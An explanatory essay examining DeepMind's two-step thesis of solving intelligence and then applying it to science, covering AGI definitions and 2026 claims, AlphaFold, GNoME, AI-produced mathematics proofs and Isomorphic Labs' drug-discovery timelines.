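# "Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else": DeepMind's founding thesis

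## What the plan says and how to tell whether step one is done

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's founding thesis is a two-step plan to build general intelligence and then apply it to all other problems, especially in science and medicine.

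Hassabis, then chief executive, retold the original pitch in a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June. In 2010 he pitched the idea to the few venture capital firms in Britain. The business plan was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He recalled that investors were "quite confused", but said "we really meant it".

He used "solving intelligence" to mean building AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Ideally, the builders would come to understand intelligence along the way, and could then use AGI to study old puzzles such as consciousness and dreaming. "Everything else" meant medicine and the big questions in science, "all of them". He now includes productivity and much else outside the laboratory. He also said the company might go back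 to using that exact mission statement.

DeepMind's official descriptions of its mission drifted from the slogan and became more restrained. The slogan was in print by 2015, when IBTimes UK reported a talk in which Hassabis likened DeepMind to the Apollo programme. A year later he told the Guardian, for its profile *The superhero of artificial intelligence*, that DeepMind was working on what was potentially a "meta-solution to any problem". In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) wrote that the mission was to "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself", which put the purpose before the means. By November 2026 Google DeepMind was promising on its website to "build the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly" and to solve "some of the hardest scientific and engineering challenges of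 our time", a much easier promise to keep than solving everything.

Only step one, solving intelligence, has an end point, at least on paper. Judging the plan first requires knowing what that end point is, and the founders have defined it in more than one way.

### Where the idea came from

Hassabis took up chess at four and by thirteen was the second-best player in the world for his age, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile in the magazine 1843. As a teenager he wrote the hit video game Theme Park. While still at school he also told his friend Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems, an early form of the ambition behind step two. He later founded a studio, Elixir, to make an intricate political simulation, but the game was much reduced by the time it came out, and reviews were lukewarm. Hassabis closed the studio in 2005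 and took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences.

In August 2010 Hassabis presented his approach at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He rejected two existing routes to AGI. Researchers had spent the 1980s and 1990s trying to write down the rules of thought by hand, without the results they wanted. Others hoped to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to working out how Microsoft Excel functions by watching the transistors. He proposed to borrow the brain's methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles. Hodson reports that he also went to get one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's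 first £2 million.

Legg contributed the theory. He had helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, when using it made a researcher look like a crank, and his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, dealt with mathematical models of ideal agents. Suleyman worked on applications, leading the company's health work and launching projects with Google in areas such as data-centre energy. He left DeepMind at the end of 2019.

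The argument is older than DeepMind. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control. Hassabis's plan works even if AI never improves itself, as long as a general learner turns out to be useful on problems its makers did not have in mind.

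### Why intelligence looked like one thing to solve

Hassabis thinks intelligence is a single thing that can be solved, though it might instead be a collection of separate skills. His main reason is the brain. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls it the only existence proof of general intelligence that we have, since the same brain that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent telescopes and jets. He had drawn a similar lesson from chess in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hassabis was more impressed by Kasparov, who could also speak five languages and drive a car. Deep Blue's programmers had put its chess knowledge in by hand, and none of it was useful for anything else.

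Legg had a mathematical reason. In 2007 he and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence*, which starts from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent under test, whether a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment: anything the agent can observe and act in and that hands out rewards, such as a game with a score.
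- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that stops at 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. A 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth, so simple environments dominate.
- Σ adds up the weighted scores over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, but the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total between 0 and 1.

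The formula gives a high score to an agent that does fairly well almost everywhere, and a score near zero to one that plays perfect chess but fails at everything else. If the formula is right, progress toward "solving intelligence" at least means increasing this one quantity.

Nobody can calculate it, though. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean ruling out every shorter one, and no general procedure can determine whether each of those will ever stop running. Researchers can estimate the measure from a sample of environments, but the estimate then depends on the sample. The weights are a worse problem because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, proved in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid, and they called the measure "entirely subjective".

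Another difficulty is the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if all possible problems count equally, no search method beats any other on average. Legg and Hutter avoid this by giving simple environments more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does better. Hassabis conceded to Manyika that "no practical system can be optimized for every possible task simultaneously", but he argues that the problems found in nature are not a random sample of all possible problems. Cells, mountains and orbits have stable structure because they evolved or survived over time, and he thinks a neural network can probably learn that structure.

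That is a reasonable empirical bet, but it means that solving intelligence can't require reaching the top of Legg's scale. The workable goal is to match the human mind, the one general learner that already exists, and Hassabis's definition of AGI sets the same goal.

### Games first, then language

DeepMind began with games because they are self-contained, allow endless practice and have a clear objective function, a quantity to maximise. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a score. Hardly anyone had made the method work beyond toy problems. The team's program, DQN, received about 20,000 pixels of an Atari screen and no information about the rules or the position of the ball. At Pong it lost 21–0 for what felt to Hassabis like six months ("maybe it was only two"), while the company's money ran down. Then it won a point, soon it won whole games,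 and it went on to learn 49 Atari titles. DeepMind trained a fresh copy for each title, so only the learning method was general. The team then built AlphaGo. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search, so the program learned which moves were plausible and examined only those. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol with strategies that no human had tried. Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to come up with something new, and the team started AlphaFold, its protein-structure project, as soon as it got home from Seoul.

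Language was not part of this route. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers handled it. (A transformer is the neural network design, published by Google Brain in 2017, that underlies today's chatbots.) He had not expected a system to learn language from the internet without acting in a real or simulated world. He tentatively suggests that text contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that human testers add a little more when they approve or reject a model's answers. The leading candidates for step one are now general-purpose models, single systems that handle many kinds of task. The brain was the centre of the pitch in 2010, but it proved a less direct guide than large amounts of text. Hassabis says he has no doubt that general-purpose models will form the backbone of AGI, but he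 leaves open whether making them bigger is enough or whether AGI will take a few more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

### What would count as done

Hassabis described his tests to Manyika in early 2026. He wants an exhaustive search for weaknesses, because models that could do hard mathematics failed at easy mathematics when someone reworded the question, and a person with the same ability wouldn't. He also wants a system to be creative enough to ask good questions as well as answer them. For example, it might propose a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis or invent a game as elegant as Go. He would want several such cases before he considered the system even a candidate.

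His sharpest test is to train a model on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no", he said.

The test is appealing but hard to run. Far less text survives from before 1910 than a modern model is trained on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to read. A success would be suspect if even one later textbook had slipped into the training data. Passing also requires doing what one man did, and nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed despite having general intelligence. The test makes sense if the standard is "everything a human mind has ever done", but it is far too hard if the standard is "as capable as a person".

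In that interview, Hassabis complained that language models could not learn a new game. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that carried its reasoning over from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Hassabis's complaint now looks outdated, although ARC Prize warns against treating a full score as proof of AGI.

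Whether AI has met the creativity test is harder to judge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November, AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity and a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hassabis had used the hypothesis as an example of something a creative machine should be able to pose, whereas here AI helped prove a conjecture that Bernhard Riemann had posed. VentureBeat says humans still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The gravity framework is closer to what Hassabis asked for, since he named new physics as a sign of real invention, and it will count if physicists find that it holds up.

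Consistency is harder to measure with a benchmark, because a high score does not show whether the model would slip if someone reworded the questions. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result suggests one kind of inconsistency, since the same model scored 37 points higher when the software around it changed. Counting this against Astra is a little unfair, because the standard setup did not carry over its earlier reasoning, and a person who kept forgetting the last few moves would also do badly.

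Hassabis and his colleagues still treated step one as unfinished. In September, Google DeepMind opened a think tank called the DeepMind Institute, which Legg, Manyika and Hassabis introduced with the words "As we near AGI". *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026) reported that they admitted the technology still lacked consistency and creativity.

### The people who say it has already happened

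Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters before the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors behind the model. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reported both remarks. Huang had said much the same in March, but using a different definition of AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that he was then answering a podcaster who had defined it as an AI able to build a technology business worth $1 billion.

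The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test with his September claim, and that no generally accepted test exists. Their companies do have definitions, as does LEAP, an expert forecasting panel. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP's survey with other predictions.

| Whose definition | What counts as AGI | Who says what in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | Hassabis: a few years away |
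| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Brockman: "AGI era"; Legg: not yet met |
| Nvidia | Top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields | Huang: arrived |
| LEAP panel | Beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median forecast: 2050 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Nvidia's standard consists of exams, which are what these models do best, so Huang's position is easy to defend by his own definition. LEAP's panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results, and some of its members may already think its 2050 estimate is too late.

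In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Hassabis considers it a gap that models don't keep learning after training, but Brockman regards that as an engineering detail. He thinks that if a system writes notes to itself and behaves like something that learns, it doesn't matter whether the memory is in the network or in a scratchpad. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this view some support, since carrying the model's reasoning forward raised its score from 62.7% to nearly perfect.

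Legg rejected both claims in an interview with the Financial Times, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He argued that Astra is impressive but falls short of OpenAI's own definition. The test results support his view. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Most paid work looks more like the last two tests. Financial markets did not react either. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' argument that if explosive growth were coming, it should already show in real interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more. Interest rates are evidence about growth, however, and a machine could match the human mind years before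 the economy reorganised around it.

Legg kept his old forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He has explained the term elsewhere as an agent that can do the cognitive things we would typically expect of a person. He counts developing new theories in physics as part of full AGI, which he expects some years later. Hassabis, who sets a higher bar for AGI, told the Stanford audience he expects it around 2030, give or take a year. A machine could therefore meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI in 2028 and still fail the 1910 test.

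## How step two works on a scientific problem

Hassabis did not wait for AGI before starting on "everything else". He looked for scientific problems that the AI of the day could already handle, and in their conversation Hassabis and Manyika went through the three conditions he checks:

- The problem amounts to a search through an enormous number of combinations, far too many to try one by one.
- There is enough data for a system to learn what that space of answers looks like, or a simulator that can produce more data. Ideally there are both.
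- There is a clear objective function. In nature it might be free energy, which a physical system tends to lower as it settles.

Many problems meet the three conditions, so Hassabis also asks how much a solution would be worth. He pictures knowledge as a tree and prefers root-node problems, whose solutions open new branches of research. Protein structure was one, because drug discovery and the study of disease both build on it. He also named fusion energy, weather, materials design and fundamental mathematics. Choosing among problems takes human judgement, because the conditions only establish that a machine can search for an answer, and that answer may not lead to further research.

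### Why a learned model makes the search possible

Hassabis puts the number of shapes an average protein could take at roughly 10^300, far more than Go's 10^170 positions. A computer that had tested a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Yet proteins in the body fold within milliseconds, so some regularity must rule out nearly all the shapes. Hassabis bet that a neural network could learn that regularity.

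The heavy computation happens in advance, during training, when the network learns patterns from many solved cases. It then uses those patterns to narrow a new case down to the few answers worth considering, as AlphaGo did with plausible moves. Unlike an exhaustive search, this method doesn't prove that it has found the best answer, but its answer is usually close. Hassabis calls AlphaFold's approximation "good enough for practical purposes".

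### AlphaFold 2, from sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take years. Biologists had been trying for half a century to compute a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone, but simulating the physics took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins.

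DeepMind had barely enough data. Structural biologists had deposited about 150,000 structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and Hassabis told McDowell's Stanford audience that most people expected to wait another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind supplemented the real structures with predicted ones. It trained a first version of the network, ran it on about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure and kept the most confident predictions. It then trained the network again from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from those predictions and a quarter from real structures, which improved accuracy considerably.

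AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a shape in four stages:

1. It searches genetic databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences in a table. *Starting at Go* explains why this helps: amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over the course of evolution, even if they sit far apart on the chain. Columns that vary together are therefore a clue to what touches what.
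2. The network builds a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and passes information back and forth between the two tables through 48 blocks of processing. Its design reflects a fact of geometry. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
3. Another part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a loose rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at one point, and shifts and rotates them into place. It may break the chain along the way, which lets it correct one region without rearranging the rest.
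4. The system feeds the result back through the network several times, then gives each amino acid a score for how reliable its position is.

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold's network mainly to minimise the distance between the atom positions it predicted and those experimenters had measured. They write that it produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Hassabis instead describes the goal as minimising free energy. Most entries in the archive come from crystals, so *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* treats AlphaFold's output as the shape a protein takes in conditions where it is likely to crystallise, which may differ from its lowest-energy shape in the body. Measurements were probably the better target, because nobody had an energy formula that was both accurate and fast, but training on them gave AlphaFold the archive's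 biases.

### The blind test

Every two years, structural biologists run a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect unpublished structures that laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, so no one can look up the answers. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes how they send out only the sequences and typically give entrants three weeks to return their predictions. The targets are harder on average than a random recent structure.

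CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the percentage of backbone atoms that lie within a set distance of their true position, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, which was 25 points above the next best. Its typical backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up.

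CASP's organisers worried that DeepMind might have cheated. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, therefore set an extra test, a membrane protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for about ten years. AlphaFold's model enabled his group to solve it. CASP announced an AI solution to the challenge of predicting protein structures, and added that it built on the work of hundreds of researchers.

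The system was nearly as accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 Å. Predicting the structure of a protein of ordinary length took about a minute on one graphics processor, so DeepMind could run the system on nearly all catalogued proteins. According to a note on Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), those predictions were released in July 2022. There were about 200 million, all free to use and accompanied by reliability scores.

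### What AlphaFold does not give

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one static structure, but many proteins work by moving. The enzyme adenylate kinase switches between an open and a closed shape and needs both. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed one. Accuracy also drops when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, or when a protein gets its shape mainly from contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to pairs of interacting molecules, including DNA and small drug-like compounds, but a living cell involves long cascades of such interactions.

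AlphaFold also does not show how a protein folds. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network, which look like something folding up when viewed in order. But these structures are stages in a calculation, and no evidence links them to the path a real protein takes. "Solved" therefore applies to predicting the final shape. That shape is only a starting point for a drug, since chemists still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein safely in a patient.

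### GNoME and the wrong objective

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that searches for new inorganic crystals, the sort of solid used in batteries and computer chips. The problem seemed to fit Hassabis's conditions as well as protein structure did. Elements can combine into crystals in far more ways than anyone could try. Researchers already had data on about 48,000 stable crystals, and a standard quantum-mechanical simulation could estimate the energy of any new candidate. The search also had a clear objective, which was to find stable crystals, meaning those whose elements could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds.

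GNoME generated candidate structures, and the team checked the promising ones by simulation and retrained the network on the results. Merchant and colleagues reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 380,000 that they considered the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's predicted structures. Google DeepMind compared the new structures to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

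The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 critique and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on familiar compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements such as promethium, which are too scarce for most practical purposes. They also objected to calling the results materials, because they held that a compound becomes a material when it does something useful. They thought the method had promise but needed more input from chemists who know how to make crystals.

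The next stage also went badly. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, used Google DeepMind's data to help choose its targets and reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the work in 2024 and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same sites at random, whereas the simulation was based on an ordered arrangement. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for its own automated materials laboratory in Britain, so it evidently accepts that the candidates need to be made and tested.

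AlphaFold was built to predict protein shapes that people had measured, and outsiders then tested it on shapes that were not in its training data. GNoME was built to predict a calculated energy. Chemists wanted new materials they could make and use, and the energy was only a proxy for that. GNoME met Hassabis's condition of having a clear objective, but the objective was the wrong one. This may be partly why successes on AlphaFold's scale are rare. Hassabis said at Stanford that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds".

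### Did any of this need general intelligence?

AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can help solve scientific problems, but it offers little support for solving intelligence first. Hassabis calls it "a specialized hybrid system". Its designers built knowledge of proteins into the network, it can only predict molecular structures, and it arrived years before he expects AGI.

The thesis needs evidence from systems that nobody built for the specific problem they solve, and DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structures. Defenders of the plan can argue that DeepMind's research on general learning gave the AlphaFold team its methods and the confidence to attempt the problem. They are partly right, since the project grew out of AlphaGo. But attention, the network's central technique, had already worked well in language processing, and any well-funded protein laboratory could have borrowed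 it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies partly on general-purpose AI. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, separate code scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. Google also used it to improve job scheduling in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

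AlphaEvolve benefits from Gemini's generality. Gemini has already learned a great deal from text and code, so AlphaEvolve does not need a new dataset for each problem. But someone still has to write the code that scores the answers, so the system is limited to problems where a computer can evaluate them.

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, works on proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It settled nine of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

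### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of the year's famous proofs, mostly with general-purpose models. In July, Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one polynomial map can be reversed by another. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The public also uses Claude Fable 5 for writing and coding.

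Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics. Its statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, credited "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" and put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November was a collaboration between Alpöge and internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, so only part of the credit belongs to the models.

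OpenAI's largest release came on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. Of the results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. Leech and colleagues judge at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

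OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model" that the company is working to release, and gives the average effort as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most results came from one prompt to one agent. This is the best argument so far for step one, because a single model produced results in most broad areas of mathematics, whereas AlphaFold took a specialist team years of work on one problem. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each new problem cost between $100 and $1,000. Training the model cost vastly more, but its owner can spread that cost over all its other uses.

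The overall effect was still unclear in August, when *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to benchmark. In December djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

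The two steps have overlapped, because general-purpose models that Hassabis doesn't count as AGI are already doing step two, at least in mathematics. The plan's larger promise depends on whether other sciences follow. Mathematics makes the plan look better than most sciences would, because it meets Hassabis's three conditions unusually well.

If a proof has 50 steps and each step offers 100 plausible moves, there are 10^100 possible proofs, so the search space is certainly big enough. Centuries of written mathematics provide the data, and a proof checker such as Lean lets a system generate and test as much new material as its owner can pay for. Most importantly, the objective is almost exactly what people want. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, and checking it doesn't require growing a crystal or treating a patient. The main gap is that someone must confirm that the Lean statement means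 the same as the original conjecture. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof at first, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into checkable form was changing the field.

A pass-or-fail mark has the drawback of giving no credit for being close, whereas AlphaFold's error in ångströms gave the network a measure of how far off it was. Models need good mathematical instincts to make progress under pass-or-fail marking. Astra scored far lower on ordinary office tasks, which suggests that those instincts do not automatically carry over to messier work.

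### Who sets the problem

People also posed the other famous problems, not only the Riemann hypothesis. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that a user now need only paste a link to an open problem into Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, perhaps add some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. But this recipe begins with a problem that a respected mathematician cared enough about to write down and publicise, and much of the skill went into choosing it. The same was true of First Proof, a June 2026 test in which AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of ten research problems (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Those problems had come up naturally in the contributors' own research (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

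Hassabis told Manyika that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". If he is right, the 2026 results cover the easier part, though people spent careers on it. Open-problem lists also contain only questions precise enough to have a recognisable answer, and much of biology and medicine has no such list.

It is also too early to say how many of the solved problems were root-node problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but only by changing the exponent on a logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. He still expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, or once people hand that job to AI as well. That understanding may take a while. In August Alpöge announced that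 the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling a long-standing question in geometry, and published a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" as to be a problem in itself.

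## What still stands between an answer and a solved problem

A proof that passes a computer check can settle a conjecture the same day, but a promising molecule has to be tested in patients before anyone knows whether it works as a drug. Most of "everything else" is more like the molecule. Building intelligence first makes sense if a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to solving those problems, but AGI will help less than the slogan suggests if the main obstacle is a lack of experiments, money or political agreement. Drug development is a good test case because Hassabis also runs a company that is trying to do it with AI.

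### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 under Alphabet, Google's parent company, to build on AlphaFold and design medicines. Quartz quoted his statement that its mission is to "solve all disease". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts its total funding at $7.7 billion, most of it from a single round in November 2026. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson are partners.

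Isomorphic works on the steps that come after predicting a protein's shape. A drug designer needs to know where a molecule will attach to the protein and how tightly it will bind, and the company's software, IsoDDE, predicts both. In the company's own tests, on the cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed small molecules correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3. Chemists still have to make the molecules and test them.

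No Isomorphic drug had reached a patient by early December 2026. Hassabis had said in 2025 that the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical work, which comes before any human takes a drug. That correction is a little hard to reconcile with a July 2025 interview in which the company's then president described preparations for human trials (Nolan, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, 2025).

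When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the November funding, Hassabis still spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The company reported positive pre-clinical results but published no data with them, and it did not name a first drug candidate or give a date for the first dose. On 4 December, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reported that the company had not yet begun human trials.

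Isomorphic, founded in 2021, has no medicine on sale, which is normal for a drug company of its age. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that going from a disease target to a marketable drug takes ten years on average and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. He also said Isomorphic had about 17 programmes under way. But the company's central promise is speed. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that it hopes to cut drug discovery from years to months, and after five years there is no public evidence that it can.

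### When only discovery gets faster

Computer engineers use a formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that the improved part takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery 12 times faster, p is 1/3, s is 12, and discovery shrinks from four years to four months. The whole process now takes about 8.3 years, a speed-up of 1.44. Even if discovery took no time, the drug would still need eight years, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.5.

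Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, suggested that AI could eventually cut five years from the average discovery timeline, but she said no algorithm can bypass human safety trials (Fortune, 2026). Human testing typically takes seven years, according to MIT Technology Review.

The formula follows a single successful drug, so it leaves out one way Isomorphic could improve drug development. Hassabis also wants a process that produces "dozens of drugs each year", which depends on how many candidates fail. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company has to pay for ten to get one medicine. If one in two succeeded, each medicine would take just as long, but the same money and pool of trial volunteers would produce five times as many. In an essay for the OECD, Szalay sees AI's real potential in drug development as reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials, though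 the trials would remain. Even among drugs that reach trials, well over 60% fail.

So far there is little sign that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed in clinical trials. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials look for evidence that it works. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the few AI drugs to reach trials have tended to do better than usual in Phase I, but that the advantage may not last. Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. According to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". AI-derived drugs have the same trouble in Phase II as other drugs, despite more than $40 billion of venture capital this decade.

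Software that predicts how molecules behave can help chemists rule out unsuitable ones, which improves a drug's chances in Phase I. But a well-made drug can still fail in Phase II because the protein it blocks turns out not to matter much to the disease, and better predictions of how the drug and protein fit together won't reveal that.

The most encouraging result comes from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose the target and design the drug rentosertib for a scarring lung disease. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

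### What would have to change in trials

To speed up the 12-year example tenfold, developers would have to finish the whole process in 1.2 years. Even if discovery took no time, trials and approval would have to shrink from eight years to 1.2 years.

Some of that time is waste. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review by Marc Raynaud and colleagues of how AI could help recruit volunteers, organise evidence and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. They add that these tools need validation before anyone trusts the promised savings. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork, "but not the big stuff" of setting up a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites, enrolling patients and monitoring the data.

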